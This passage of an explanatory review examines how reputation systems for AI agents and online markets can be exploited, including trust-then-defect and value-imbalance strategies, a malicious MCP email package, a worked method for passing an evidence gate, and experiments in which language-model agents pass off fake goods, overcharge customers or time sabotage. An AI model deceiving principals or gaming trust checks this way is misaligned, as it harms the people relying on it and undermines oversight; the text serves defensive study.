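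The threshold drops when betrayal has milder consequences. If the agent keeps most of its score, or can return under a new name, W is close to V and even a small gain makes lying worthwhile. The threshold drops to zero when the agent knows that the current round is its last, because it has no further use for its reputation. Kerr and Cohen call this the exit problem and consider it extremely hard to prevent. If a company announces when it will replace agent A, A's principal knows which round is the last and has a reason to save the fake invoice for that week.

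Salonen and Wiberg give an example in which a board chooses between two candidates for a job in each of five rounds. The safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. The risky candidate is worth 1 if he follows a good policy and 0 if he follows a bad one. The board believes there is a one in three chance that he prefers the good policy, so it would choose the safe candidate if there were only one round. The risky candidate likes having the job, whichever policy he prefers.

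When there are five rounds, the board starts by hiring the risky candidate. If he secretly prefers the bad policy, he still follows the good one for three rounds, picks either policy with equal probability in the fourth, and follows the bad one in the fifth. The board anticipates this, and its expected total is still about 4.2, compared with 2.5 from hiring the safe candidate all five times.

The board does well because it reasons about the candidate's motives and knows which round is the last. After four good rounds, it puts the chance of another good one at only one half. The Beta score at that point is 5/6, or 0.83. The formula ignores the number of rounds left, so a group that followed the score would trust the candidate most when it should be most careful.

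Some of this applies even to a group that can't work out anyone's motives. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) separates two benefits of paying attention to an adviser's reputation. A bad adviser gives less biased advice for as long as its reputation is worth keeping, and the listener gradually learns which kind of adviser it has. In the invoice example, the company gets 20 correct answers from A, but whether they are worth having depends on how the stakes are distributed. An adversary can do little damage in its last round if the largest item is worth 2, but if that item is worth 100, the adversary gives up little by being honest beforehand compared with what it can gain at the end.

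When honest advisers can make mistakes, a wrong answer doesn't prove bad intent. Morris describes a model by Bénabou and Laroque in which advisers have imperfect information, and a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Suppose a group is 90% sure that an adviser is honest, honest advisers are wrong 20% of the time, and a dishonest one would certainly have lied on this question. After one wrong answer, the group should still be 64% sure that the adviser is honest. If honest advisers never made mistakes, one wrong answer would prove that the adviser was dishonest. An adversary can therefore lie more before losing the group's trust in a team of mediocre agents than in a team of excellent ones.

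Stakes can change over time, and someone may be able to choose them. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) study a relationship in which one party shares what it knows and the other, which may be secretly biased, acts on it. When the possible bias is large, the best arrangement for both parties is to start with small decisions and move on to larger ones. Each stake is larger than the last by a fixed factor, chosen so that a biased party gains exactly as much by betraying now as by staying trusted. In one case they consider, the factor is four, so over four rounds the decisions would make up about 1%, 5%, 19% and 75% of the total stakes.

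The largest decision comes last here, as in the pattern that A exploits, but the stakes rise in steps, so the biased partner has a reason to reveal itself earlier, when less is at stake. Because it does so with some probability along the way, each good round is evidence that the partner is trustworthy. If the stakes instead jump from 1 to 100, an adversary that knows the jump is coming has nothing to gain from an early betrayal, so its good behaviour on the small items reveals almost nothing.

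### Why the standard guarantee is little help

Hedge, a standard algorithm for making repeated decisions with feedback, combines advisers without assuming anything about their motives. It gives every adviser the same weight at first. After each round, it multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−r × loss), where r is a learning rate. To make a decision, it picks one adviser at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follows that adviser.

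The guarantee concerns regret, which is the group's expected total loss minus the total loss of the single adviser that turns out to have been best. If every loss lies between 0 and 1 and the operator sets the learning rate well, the regret over T rounds with N advisers is at most

√((T/2) × ln N)

This holds even if some advisers are adversaries that know how the algorithm works. For 21 rounds and three agents, the limit is 3.4, so if all stakes were 1, the group would make on average at most 3.4 more errors than its best member.

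With unequal stakes, the losses no longer lie between 0 and 1. The simplest fix is to divide every loss by the largest stake, apply the formula, and multiply the result by the largest stake. If the largest stake is 100, this turns 3.4 into about 340. The 21 invoices have a total stake of 120, so a group that got every one wrong would still satisfy the guarantee.

A more careful version of the proof uses each round's own stake instead of the largest stake. It replaces T with the sum of the squared stakes, which is 10,020 here, and gives a limit of 74. This limit is below the total, but it still allows the group to lose most of the large item.

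The learning rate affects the actual loss more than the choice of proof does. The best rate for 21 equal rounds is about 0.65. At that rate, after 20 rounds in which A made no errors and B and C made four each, Hedge would follow A with 87% probability, so the expected loss on the fake invoice is 87. If the operator knows the stakes in advance, the best rate is only about 0.03. Hedge then follows A with 36% probability, barely more than the one in three A would have with no record, and the expected loss drops to 36.

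Hedge is safer with the lower rate because it barely learns from small invoices, much like the rule that counts 20 of them as a fifth of a large one. But an operator can't set the rate this way without some idea of how large the stakes will get. If the operator uses the higher rate and doesn't expect the first $10,000 invoice, A will already be in charge when it arrives.

### Cheating five published systems

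Kerr and Cohen tested whether such strategies work against reputation systems that other researchers had proposed for online markets. They simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers for 1,000 days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random on half of their sales, and a third followed a deliberate cheating strategy. Buyers found out whether a seller had cheated them only after 14 days.

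An honest seller kept 25% of the price as profit. A cheat took the money and sent nothing, so one dishonest sale earned as much as four honest ones at the same price. Kerr and Cohen expressed a cheat's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, so a figure above 100% means that cheating was more profitable.

The systems differed in whose experience they used. The Beta system pooled the reports of all buyers. TRAVOS, a related system, used a buyer's own experience when there was enough of it and other buyers' reports when there wasn't. Yu and Singh's system did much the same with a different theory of probability. Tran and Cohen's system had each buyer learn only from its own purchases. Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own earlier proposal, required a seller to have enough trust units to cover the value of a sale. The seller couldn't use those units for another sale until the buyer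 had reported back, and lost them if it cheated.

In the value imbalance strategy, sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping the ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum. In another strategy, sellers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 days before the bad reports could affect their reputations, and then opened new accounts. The table shows the cheaters' profit as a share of honest profit.

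| System | Random cheating | Value imbalance | Honest 45 days, then cheating | Several strategies at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 63% | 126% | 59% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 74% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 270% | 723% |
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 139% | 6,765% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 101% | 578% |

Four of the five systems worked as intended against random cheating, but only Basic Trunits did against value imbalance, because the trust a seller gained or lost was proportional to the value of the sale. Under the Beta system, value imbalance cheats sold about 80% as much as honest sellers and still earned 26% more. Kerr and Cohen had chosen the details of the strategy arbitrarily and did not try to improve them.

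TRAVOS did much worse than the Beta system against value imbalance, although the two calculate trust in a similar way. Kerr and Cohen suggest that its buyers reacted too slowly. Once a buyer had enough good experience with a seller, it stopped listening to others, so it missed their warnings when the seller began to cheat. A group with its own long record of an agent can miss warnings in the same way if it relies on that record and ignores everyone else's.

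Behaving well and then cheating in a burst worked only the first time against the Beta system and TRAVOS. By the time the cheats returned with new accounts, buyers had found reliable sellers and preferred them to strangers. An adversary therefore has less to gain when buyers already know good alternatives.

The last column combines several strategies, including one in which sellers cheated from the start and kept replacing their accounts. The attackers ran these strategies in parallel on separate accounts, so they didn't need to know which system they faced. Accounts that buyers had learned to avoid sat idle, while the successful ones made money. No system withstood this combined attack. We can learn little from these figures about a fixed team, where an agent can't open accounts at will, but the attack in the value imbalance column doesn't depend on extra accounts.

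Buyers in the simulation always reported honestly and could see everyone's reports, which helped the reputation systems. However, two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, which made their task harder, and a buyer who wanted an unusual product may have had few honest sellers to choose from. A different mix of sellers would change the exact percentages but probably not the ranking of the systems on value imbalance, which has a clear explanation.

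### Sellers and software that turned

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because nobody can observe a seller's intentions. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed the histories of sellers on eBay. Sellers' weekly sales grew by 5% before their first negative rating and shrank by 8% after it. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect on sales.

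Sellers with a lower reputation were more likely to leave the market, and sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average just before they left. One would expect this if some of them were exploiting their reputation before quitting. A seller who knows he is about to quit no longer needs good ratings and can save money by sending poor goods or none at all.

But the same pattern would appear if struggling sellers got bad ratings and gave up, or if sellers who had lost interest in their business became careless. The lower sales after a first bad rating also fit the theory, because a seller who has lost much of the value of a clean record has less reason to protect what is left. That could explain why the next negative ratings come sooner. The averages support the exit problem as a real risk, but they can't alone show how many sellers planned to cheat.

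A clearer case of betrayal involved a tool for AI agents. In September 2025, a developer published postmark-mcp, a free package that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark was not involved in the package. According to the company, an impostor built trust over 15 versions, then made the next one secretly copy users' emails to an outside server.

Koi Security, the firm that discovered the change, reported that the earlier versions had worked flawlessly and that developers were recommending the tool to their teams. The tool's developer used a real name and had a public profile full of legitimate projects. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* explains that people have to give such a tool access to their email to use it. The later versions therefore kept the permissions that users had granted because they trusted the earlier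 ones.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September. If these dates are right, the developer built up a record of fifteen good versions in about two days. That is hard to reconcile with Koi Security's description of a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, and Koi has some interest in a dramatic story because it sells protection against such packages. A count of good results can mean little when the person being judged decides how quickly to produce them.

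The case differs from the invoice example in some ways. The package was a tool that agents used, and it had no vote or formula-based score. Users apparently relied on its name, its developer's profile and the fact that it worked. Some of that trust was in Postmark, whose name the package had borrowed. The developer used the harmful version to copy every email rather than waiting for a valuable one, so the possible harm depended on how many people had installed the tool and what they were sending.

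The warning also came late. Koi Security published its findings on 25 September, eight days after the harmful version appeared. OSV, a public database of malicious software, added its entry, *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), on 26 September. Anyone who checked the package's record in the meantime would have found no warning.

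## Can a good record on one skill be used to win trust on another?

An agent's overall score depends on both which tasks it has done and how well it did them. Suppose agent D gets 90% of invoices right but only 50% of contracts, while agent E gets 65% of invoices and 80% of contracts. If each has handled equal numbers of both, E has the better overall record, 72.5% against 70%. For the same mix of work, sending invoices to D and contracts to E would get 85% right, compared with 72.5% if E did everything.

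The overall score can also favour the wrong agent. If D had handled 100 invoices and only four contracts, its record would be 92 out of 104, or 88%, and the company would prefer it for contracts too. Credit from invoices counts in full on contracts, a flaw similar to value imbalance. In an open market with a single score, D can carry out cross-skill laundering just by taking jobs it is good at and then bidding for the others.

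Markets for human freelancers have the same problem. In *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016) used more than a million completed jobs on the freelancing site oDesk to predict workers' performance from their feedback in each category of work. The predictions were up to 25% more accurate than feedback-based baselines. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis recommend showing different scores for different kinds of job.

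### Fourteen agents and seven apps

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, asked whether language-model agents differ enough to make separate scores worthwhile. They used published results from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which a program checks whether an agent has completed its task. Fourteen agents had each attempted the same 168 tasks. Each agent paired one of four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, with one of four scaffolds, the programs that organise a model's planning and actions. Xia and Wang treated each task's main app as the skill, which gave seven skills: files, phone, notes, bill splitting, music, to-do lists and payments.

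The best single agent had an average score of 0.743 out of 1. Picking the best agent for each app raised the average to 0.784 and the share of tasks fully completed from 48.8% to 54.2%. Different agents were best at phone tasks, payments and music.

Some of this gain may be luck, because Xia and Wang picked the best agent for each app from the same results they used to measure the gain. Each app had only 24 tasks on average, so an agent that completes half its tasks would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. When Xia and Wang split the tasks by difficulty, which left about 9 to 12 per app, the gain rose to between 0.059 and 0.089. On a harder set with about 48 tasks per app, it fell to 0.010. They attribute this pattern to how strongly the skills are correlated, but luck would also produce larger gains with fewer tasks per app. Choosing the agents on one set of tasks and measuring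 them on another would have separated the two explanations.

The agents are also old. Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completes 80.6% of the same 168 tasks on its own, and about 89% with advice drawn from practice tasks. Choosing the best of the fourteen older agents for each task, with hindsight, would have completed only 79.8%. Routing by skill helps less when one agent can do nearly everything, though a market will usually include weaker and cheaper agents too.

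### Borrowing evidence from other skills

The drawback of separate scores is that they divide an already short record into shorter ones. An agent that has done 21 tasks spread evenly across seven skills has only three results per skill. An agent that is right 80% of the time will get all three right about half the time, but one that is right only 60% of the time will also do so about one time in five.

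The usual remedy is to borrow evidence from related skills. Xia and Wang estimate an agent's ability on a skill as a weighted average of its scores on all skills:

estimate = sum of (coupling × tasks × score) / sum of (coupling × tasks)

Both sums run over all skills. The coupling is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a result on one skill counts towards another, and a skill's coupling with itself is 1. Suppose an agent gets 1 of 2 phone tasks and 18 of 20 note-taking tasks right, and the coupling between the two skills is 0.1. The 20 note-taking tasks then count as two phone tasks, with 1.8 successes, so the phone estimate is (1 + 1.8) / (2 + 2), or 0.70. It would be 0.50 with a coupling of 0 and 0.86 with a coupling of 1.

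Using an honest agent's record on one skill to judge its ability at another is reasonable because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between those from different categories. Across the fourteen AppWorld agents, the average correlation between apps was 0.79.

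Xia and Wang measure the benefit using routing regret. The router is the program that assigns tasks to agents. For each skill, they subtract the true ability of the agent the router picks from that of the best available agent, then average the differences over all skills. If the best phone agent has an ability of 0.9 and the router picks one with 0.6, the regret on phone tasks is 0.3.

In a simulation with twelve very different agents, four skills and one result per skill, borrowing evidence across skills cut regret from 0.176 to 0.107. A coupling of 0.1 gave nearly all of this benefit, which disappeared as records grew longer. When the skills were uncorrelated, borrowing at a fixed coupling made choices worse.

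It isn't always obvious which skills are related. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave phone-operating agents the same goals in different apps, such as adding an entry in two different calendar apps. Eleven agents completed an average of 38.7% of tasks in the apps of an established benchmark, but 27.3% in other apps with the same function. The agents that did best in the original apps generally saw their success rates fall the most, so a strong record in one calendar app may be a poor guide to performance in another.

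An alternative is to drop fixed skill labels. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), debating agents look up past debates that resemble the current one and give more weight to a peer whose similar answers in those debates were right. Trust earned on one task still carries over to another, but through similarity rather than a coupling between skills.

### From note-taking to phone tasks

Sellers of ordinary products have also tried to transfer a reputation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the supplement maker Bountiful for manipulating Amazon product pages so that new supplements appeared to have more ratings and higher averages than they did. The FTC calls this review hijacking. An agent that exploits borrowing doesn't have to misrepresent its record, because its results on the easy skill are real, so verifying those results doesn't prevent the attack.

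Xia and Wang added hypothetical attackers to the AppWorld records, without running any models. The main attacker had a perfect record in note-taking but no record or ability in phone tasks. Honest agents' scores on these two skills had a correlation of 0.86, and by Xia and Wang's measure, routing by skill was worth 0.19 on this pair. An operator would therefore have had good reason to use an agent's note-taking record to decide whether to trust it with phone tasks.

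With the coupling at 0.1, the router gave the phone tasks to the attacker, and the regret rose from 0 to 0.94. This figure seems to cover phone tasks alone, because the attacker is good at note-taking and so an average over all seven apps could not exceed 6/7, or about 0.86. The router replaced an agent that scored about 0.94 on phone tasks with one that couldn't do them at all.

The attacker also distorted the test that Xia and Wang propose for deciding whether to use separate scores, which compares the best agent for each skill with the best agent overall. The attacker's only score was perfect, so it looked like the best agent overall, and the apparent value of routing by skill fell from +0.19 to −0.06. An operator who then returned to a single overall score would have ranked the attacker first for everything.

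### Why one task is enough

The attack costs almost nothing because of the way the estimate averages the evidence. Suppose the attacker has done B note-taking tasks with an average score of s, and no phone tasks. The phone tasks add nothing to either sum, which leaves

phone estimate = (coupling × B × s) / (coupling × B) = s

The coupling and B cancel, so one perfect note-taking task gives the attacker a phone estimate of 1, just as 24 do. Lowering the coupling therefore doesn't stop the attack unless it is lowered to zero. Xia and Wang report that the attack worked at couplings of 0.05 and above, but 0.05 was probably just the smallest positive value they tried. Splitting 24 tasks among up to six identities worked equally well, as did whitewashing followed by eight note-taking tasks under the new name.

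The cancellation happens because the formula uses raw averages, which make no allowance for a short record. The Beta score avoids this by adding two extra answers, one right and one wrong. If the phone estimate included them, a single note-taking task at a coupling of 0.1 would give the attacker 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, and 24 tasks would give it 0.77. An honest agent with 22 of 24 phone tasks right would have 0.88 before any borrowing, and the attacker would need 67 note-taking tasks to beat it. Xia and Wang didn't test this change, which would make the attack take more work but wouldn't stop a patient attacker.

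### Four defences

Xia and Wang tried four defences, and only an evidence gate stopped the attack. Under this rule, an agent can't borrow from its scores on other skills until it has at least one checked result on the skill being scored. The attacker had no phone results, so its other skills couldn't raise its phone score, and the regret fell back to 0.

Adaptive coupling multiplies the coupling by the measured correlation between two skills, so unrelated skills share nothing. This is sensible when agents are honest, and in the simulations it avoided the harm from borrowing between uncorrelated skills. But note-taking and phone scores were correlated, so the attacker could still borrow trust between them. That correlation describes honest agents, and an attacker doesn't have to follow it.

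Capped borrowing, which limits how much evidence can come from other skills, failed because a cap shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction equally when there is no direct evidence, so the estimate doesn't change. A cap would work much better with the Beta score, which adds two extra answers, one good and one bad. If borrowed evidence could never count for more than two tasks, an agent with no phone results could not get a phone estimate above 3/4, however many notes it took.

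The last defence flagged any agent with a perfect record on the easy skill and none on the target skill. It identified every attacker with no false alarms, but the router kept sending tasks to the flagged agents because the defence had no mechanism to stop it.

The tests understated the practical drawbacks of both the gate and the detector. Every honest agent in the data had attempted all 168 tasks, so none was new to phone tasks. In a real market, an honest agent with a perfect note-taking record and no phone record would look exactly like the attacker. The gate would block borrowed evidence for this agent when it is most useful, because the agent has no direct evidence.

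### Getting past the gate

An attacker can pass the gate by attempting one phone task, even if it fails. The attempt gives it a direct result, so it can borrow again, but the failure counts against it. The table applies the formula with a coupling of 0.1 and a perfect note-taking record.

| Phone record | Note-taking tasks | Phone estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None, no gate | 1 | 1.00 |
| None, no gate | 24 | 1.00 |
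| One failure | 24 | 0.71 |
| One failure | 64 | 0.86 |
| Two failures | 64 | 0.76 |

In Xia and Wang's test, an attacker with one planted failure needed 64 note-taking tasks to win back the phone work. With two, four or eight planted failures, it could not win the work back with up to 64 tasks. They describe this as a lot of work for the attacker, but an attacker has no reason to plant more than one failure. Sixty-four easy tasks may also be little work for fast software.

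The same arithmetic explains why another of their attackers, called a sleeper, failed even without the gate. It had 24 perfect note-taking results and some genuine phone results, including failures. At a coupling of 0.1, the 24 results count as only 2.4, so a single phone failure with no successes lowers the estimate to 2.4/3.4, or 0.71. That was too low to beat the honest agents. At a coupling of 1, the estimate would have been 24/25, or 0.96. The low coupling protected the router here, but it did nothing against an attacker with no phone record.

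Unlike this sleeper, an agent in a trust-then-defect attack has a good record on the relevant skill rather than on a different one, so the gate doesn't stop it.

An attacker that can complete one easy phone task has an easier way to win trust. One success in one attempt gives it a phone score of 1 in the raw formula, and perfect note-taking results keep the score there. Xia and Wang didn't test this case. Requiring ten direct results instead of one would make the attack harder, but honest agents would also have to wait longer before they could borrow from their record on another skill.

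### Keeping the records apart

Several designs give an agent a separate reputation for each kind of work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes signed credentials for particular skills, so that a client can look for the skill it needs instead of relying on a general score. A client that requires a credential for phone tasks would not be misled by a good record in note-taking, though the credential is only as reliable as the check used to issue it.

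*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) replaces a single reputation score with a list of numbers that represents an agent's standing across topics. In a test with 50 simulated agents, an attack called reputation laundering left the quality of search results unchanged. But the attack passed credit from one agent to another through an intermediary, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent could use its own record on one skill to get work on another. The test also counted a search result as correct if the agent worked in the right field, regardless of how good the agent was.

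*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes giving software-engineering agents a separate reputation card for each type of task. In its example, a client needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked. The other has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and experts confirmed an 85% success rate on the audits. An overall score would probably favour the first agent. The proposed system ignores debugging, gives the expert-checked audits more weight than the scanner results, and ranks the second agent higher.

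Because the cards share no evidence, an agent can't use its debugging record to build a security record. If the categories are too broad, though, it could still fill its security card with trivial audits. Honest agents also start with an empty card in each new type of work. Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits or restricted trial tasks for such agents, but leave the right balance open. They also rank checks by how informative they are, but don't say how much more an expert review should count than a test run, which a working score would have to specify. The proposal is a conceptual design with an invented example, and they have not tested it on real agents or in a simulation.

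## Do language models exploit reputation systems without being told to?

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the attacker's strategy. But an ordinary agent, told only to do well for its principal, might discover on its own that it can exploit a good reputation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in a simulated online market. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played all ten sellers and all ten buyers for ten rounds.

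Goods advertised as high quality sell at a fixed price of $8, and the rest at $3. High-quality goods cost $4 to make and low-quality goods $2. An honest high-quality sale earns the seller $4, an honest low-quality sale earns $1, and selling a low-quality good advertised as high quality earns $6. The deceived buyer loses $4. Ratings appear after a delay, and from a certain round on, a seller can re-enter the market with a clean record.

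The prompt told sellers to maximise their profit and never told them to deceive anyone. But sellers didn't have to invent the options for doing so, because the prompt said they could advertise any quality they liked, included a calculation of the profit from passing off low quality as high, and listed re-entry among the available actions.

### What the sellers said they would do

Every round, Lei and colleagues asked each seller five questions, one for each of five weaknesses taken from Kerr and Cohen. Each question had two possible answers, and the exploitative one always came first.

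| Weakness | What the question asked, in short | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | If this were the last round, would you sell low quality? | 100% |
| Re-entry | Your frauds have earned you many bad reviews. Would you reset your identity? | 63% |
| Initial window | Buyers can't see your history yet. Would you sell low quality? | 43% |
| Value imbalance | Would you cut prices to gain a high reputation quickly? | 23% |
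| Rating delay | Would you act dishonestly until the feedback catches up? | 16% |

These percentages are shares of the 100 answers that ten sellers gave over ten rounds, averaged over five runs. They are not shares of sellers, although 100% does mean every seller in every round.

The questions plainly suggested exploiting the reputation system, so the answers are poor evidence of unprompted intent. Every seller, honest or not, read in the re-entry question that it had committed fraud. The value imbalance question was about price cuts, which aren't dishonest and which sellers in this market couldn't make. Only the rating delay question's exploitative answer contained the word "dishonestly", and sellers chose it less often than the other exploitative answers, so the wording may explain part of the ranking. Changing the order of the answers would have shown whether GPT-4o favoured the first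 one.

A more general reason for caution comes from *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, by Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, which compared the trust that GPT-4o and two similar models reported in a questionnaire with the trust they showed in investment games and when another model tried to persuade them. The correlations ranged from small to strongly negative.

### What the sellers did

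Lei and colleagues kept the answers out of the sellers' memory, so the questions can't have influenced later decisions. In the runs with the questions, the sellers cheated, listing about 132 fakes per run, or 26% of all units, and re-entering the market about 11 times. In the baseline runs for the second half of the study, they sold 45.8 fakes out of 357 units, or 13%. Every listed unit found a buyer, so these must be different runs. The rules were apparently the same in both markets, so the large gap shows how unstable the results are.

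Both figures are low for a seller that only wants profit. Buyers had so much money that ratings never prevented a sale. A seller's budget of $18 per round was enough for nine fakes, which would earn $54, or four genuine high-quality units, which would earn $16. Over a whole run, ten sellers could have made $5,400 by always cheating or $1,600 by always selling genuine high-quality units, but they made only $1,234.

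The sellers' answers about the exit problem match their conduct least. All of them said they would switch to low quality in a final round, and they knew from the prompt which round was last. Yet from the second round to the end, the ten sellers together produced only 10 to 13 low-quality units per round, including those they labelled honestly, when their budgets would have allowed 90. They produced 48 in the first round, which fits the initial window better than the exit problem.

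So GPT-4o will pass off bad goods as good without being told to. The market doesn't show that GPT-4o builds a reputation in order to exploit it later, and was unlikely to show this, because a good reputation didn't benefit sellers. The sellers didn't know that at the start, since the prompt said that higher ratings might attract more buyers.

### A market with escrow

In the second arm of the study, sellers could back a claim of high quality with $8 in escrow. A buyer who received a fake could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss.

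| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine high-quality units sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality units sold as such | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyer utility | $776 | $1,485 |

Buyers gained about $709, of which $594 came from more genuine high-quality goods and most of the rest from fewer fakes. Sellers gained too, because they had been making less than they could from honest sales.

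It is less clear why the sellers became more honest. Escrow was voluntary, and Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a calculating seller would have posted none on its fakes, since buyers bought everything anyway. At $4 for each genuine high-quality unit, $1 for each honest low-quality unit and $6 for each fake, the sales add up to exactly the reported profit, with nothing subtracted for lost deposits. Either no buyer won a challenge, or the totals leave out the penalties. If no buyer won, reading about the penalty was enough to change what sellers produced.

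Lei and colleagues then put pressure on sellers by posting a message in the sellers' shared channel about higher platform fees, an urgent loan payment, or a price war. Escrow reduced the number of fakes from 7.4 to 0 under the fee message and from 9.6 to 1.0 under the loan message, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 under the price-war message. Buyers and sellers still earned somewhat more with escrow than without it.

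Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war undermines escrow by reducing the margin on honest goods. But the message didn't change any price, cost or sale in the simulation, so no margin shrank. The number of fakes also varied widely between runs (mean 8.0, standard deviation 7.8), and five runs are too few to rule out chance.

Surprisingly, even with ratings alone, sellers in the pressure runs sold fewer than 10 fakes per run, compared with 45.8 in the market without pressure. This drop was larger than the one that came with escrow. The communication channel was open in the pressure runs and apparently closed in the baseline, so the chance to talk may have made sellers more honest, or the messages may have made them more careful.

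### Experts who cheat and customers who return

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a newer model, GPT-5.1, to study markets for expert services such as medical advice or repairs. Four customers each have a big or a small problem and don't know which. Four experts do know, and they choose between two treatments. One costs the expert $6 and solves either problem, and the other costs $2 and solves only the small one. An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment) or by charging the high price for the cheap treatment (overcharging).

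Each market ran for 16 rounds. In the version with reputation, experts kept the same label throughout, so customers could remember who had treated them badly, but they couldn't see other customers' experiences. The prompts avoided loaded words and called the two sides Player A and Player B. Erlei and Meub compared the results with those from an earlier experiment on humans by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. Each cell in the table gives the fraud rate without reputation, followed by the rate with it.

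| Experts | Under-treatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% → 64% | 79% → 62% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | 100% → 87% | 62% → 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise its own payoff | 100% → 100% | 99% → 95% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 2% → 5% | 4% → 21% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% → 3% | 7% → 7% |

The experts with no stated goal cheated almost as much as those told to be selfish, which is good evidence of unprompted exploitation. Reputation reduced their under-treatment somewhat but didn't make them honest, because every customer who got the cheap treatment then paid the high price for it. A one-sentence instruction about fairness had a far larger effect than any reputation.

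The experts didn't use reputation as cover either. They didn't need to, because customers chose mainly by price and kept returning to experts who had cheated them. When experts were told to be selfish, making them identifiable lowered customers' total income from $160 to $55, although customers could have earned $102 by staying out of the market. When experts had no stated goal, making them identifiable raised customers' income from $103 to $184. Erlei and Meub don't fully explain the difference, but it is a reason not to assume that identifiable sellers are always good for buyers.

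### Gossip that works while there is a future

Reputation produced cooperation in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's main game, a donor can pay 1 to give a recipient 5. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, but it can post a public message about the donor that future partners will read. The prompt told agents to maximise their own long-term payoff.

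In theory, donating can benefit the donor only if the game has no known end and the discount factor, the weight agents give to later rounds, is high enough (here, at least 1/5). The table shows how often agents donated. The first three columns use a discount factor of 0.99.

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end, factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
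| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 2% | 98% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 69% | 4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 0% | 73% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

All these games stopped after 36 rounds, so the versions with and without a known end differed only in what the agents had read. The first two models followed the theory almost perfectly. GPT-4o mini kept donating even when donating made no sense for a selfish agent. The prompts explained how to find the rational strategy, but DeepSeek and o4-mini stayed at 100% when that explanation was removed from the game with gossip and no known end.

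Zhu and colleagues also built a market in which sellers choose the quality of their goods and buyers post reviews. With reviews, the share of high-quality goods rose from 11% to 99% for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and from 26% to 99% for Kimi K2, but only from 0% to 13% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini, which had been generous as a donor, was therefore the least honest seller of the three.

The reasoning models behaved honestly only while a good reputation was worth having. They behaved perfectly in an endless game but refused to cooperate when they knew the game would end, so a good record in one setting would have been a poor guide to their behavior in the other. The gossip was fairly hard to abuse. When Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that never donated, praised each other and spread false criticism, agents running on most of the models still earned more than the attackers.

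### A good name in a game of deception

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents played Avalon, a game in which a hidden minority tries to sabotage the majority's missions. For each mission, a leader proposes a team and the players vote on it. Five agents played 50 games in a row and kept notes on one another. In the last 30 games, the two players with the best reputations joined teams 46% more often than the two with the worst.

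This trust had little basis, because the game assigned sides at random each time and a player's past loyalty was almost no evidence of its current side. All five players also ran on the same model with the same kinds of prompts, so their reputations probably reflected which sides they had drawn, or chance, or even their names. A saboteur with a good reputation would have got onto missions more easily, though Ellawela doesn't report how often that happened. One agent warned the others that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player was now on the evil side.

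Within a game, saboteurs often gained trust by letting early missions succeed, then sabotaged later ones. They did this in 9 of 12 games when the model was set to think longer, and in 27 of 76 when it thought only briefly. The prompt told saboteurs to deceive others while appearing trustworthy, so the deception wasn't spontaneous, but they chose the timing themselves.

Memory doesn't seem to have helped the saboteurs overall. In matched sets of games with five to ten players, the saboteurs won 40 of 60 when the agents remembered earlier games and 48 of 60 when the agents didn't. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a shared history mainly benefits deceivers.

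### Do newer models behave the same way?

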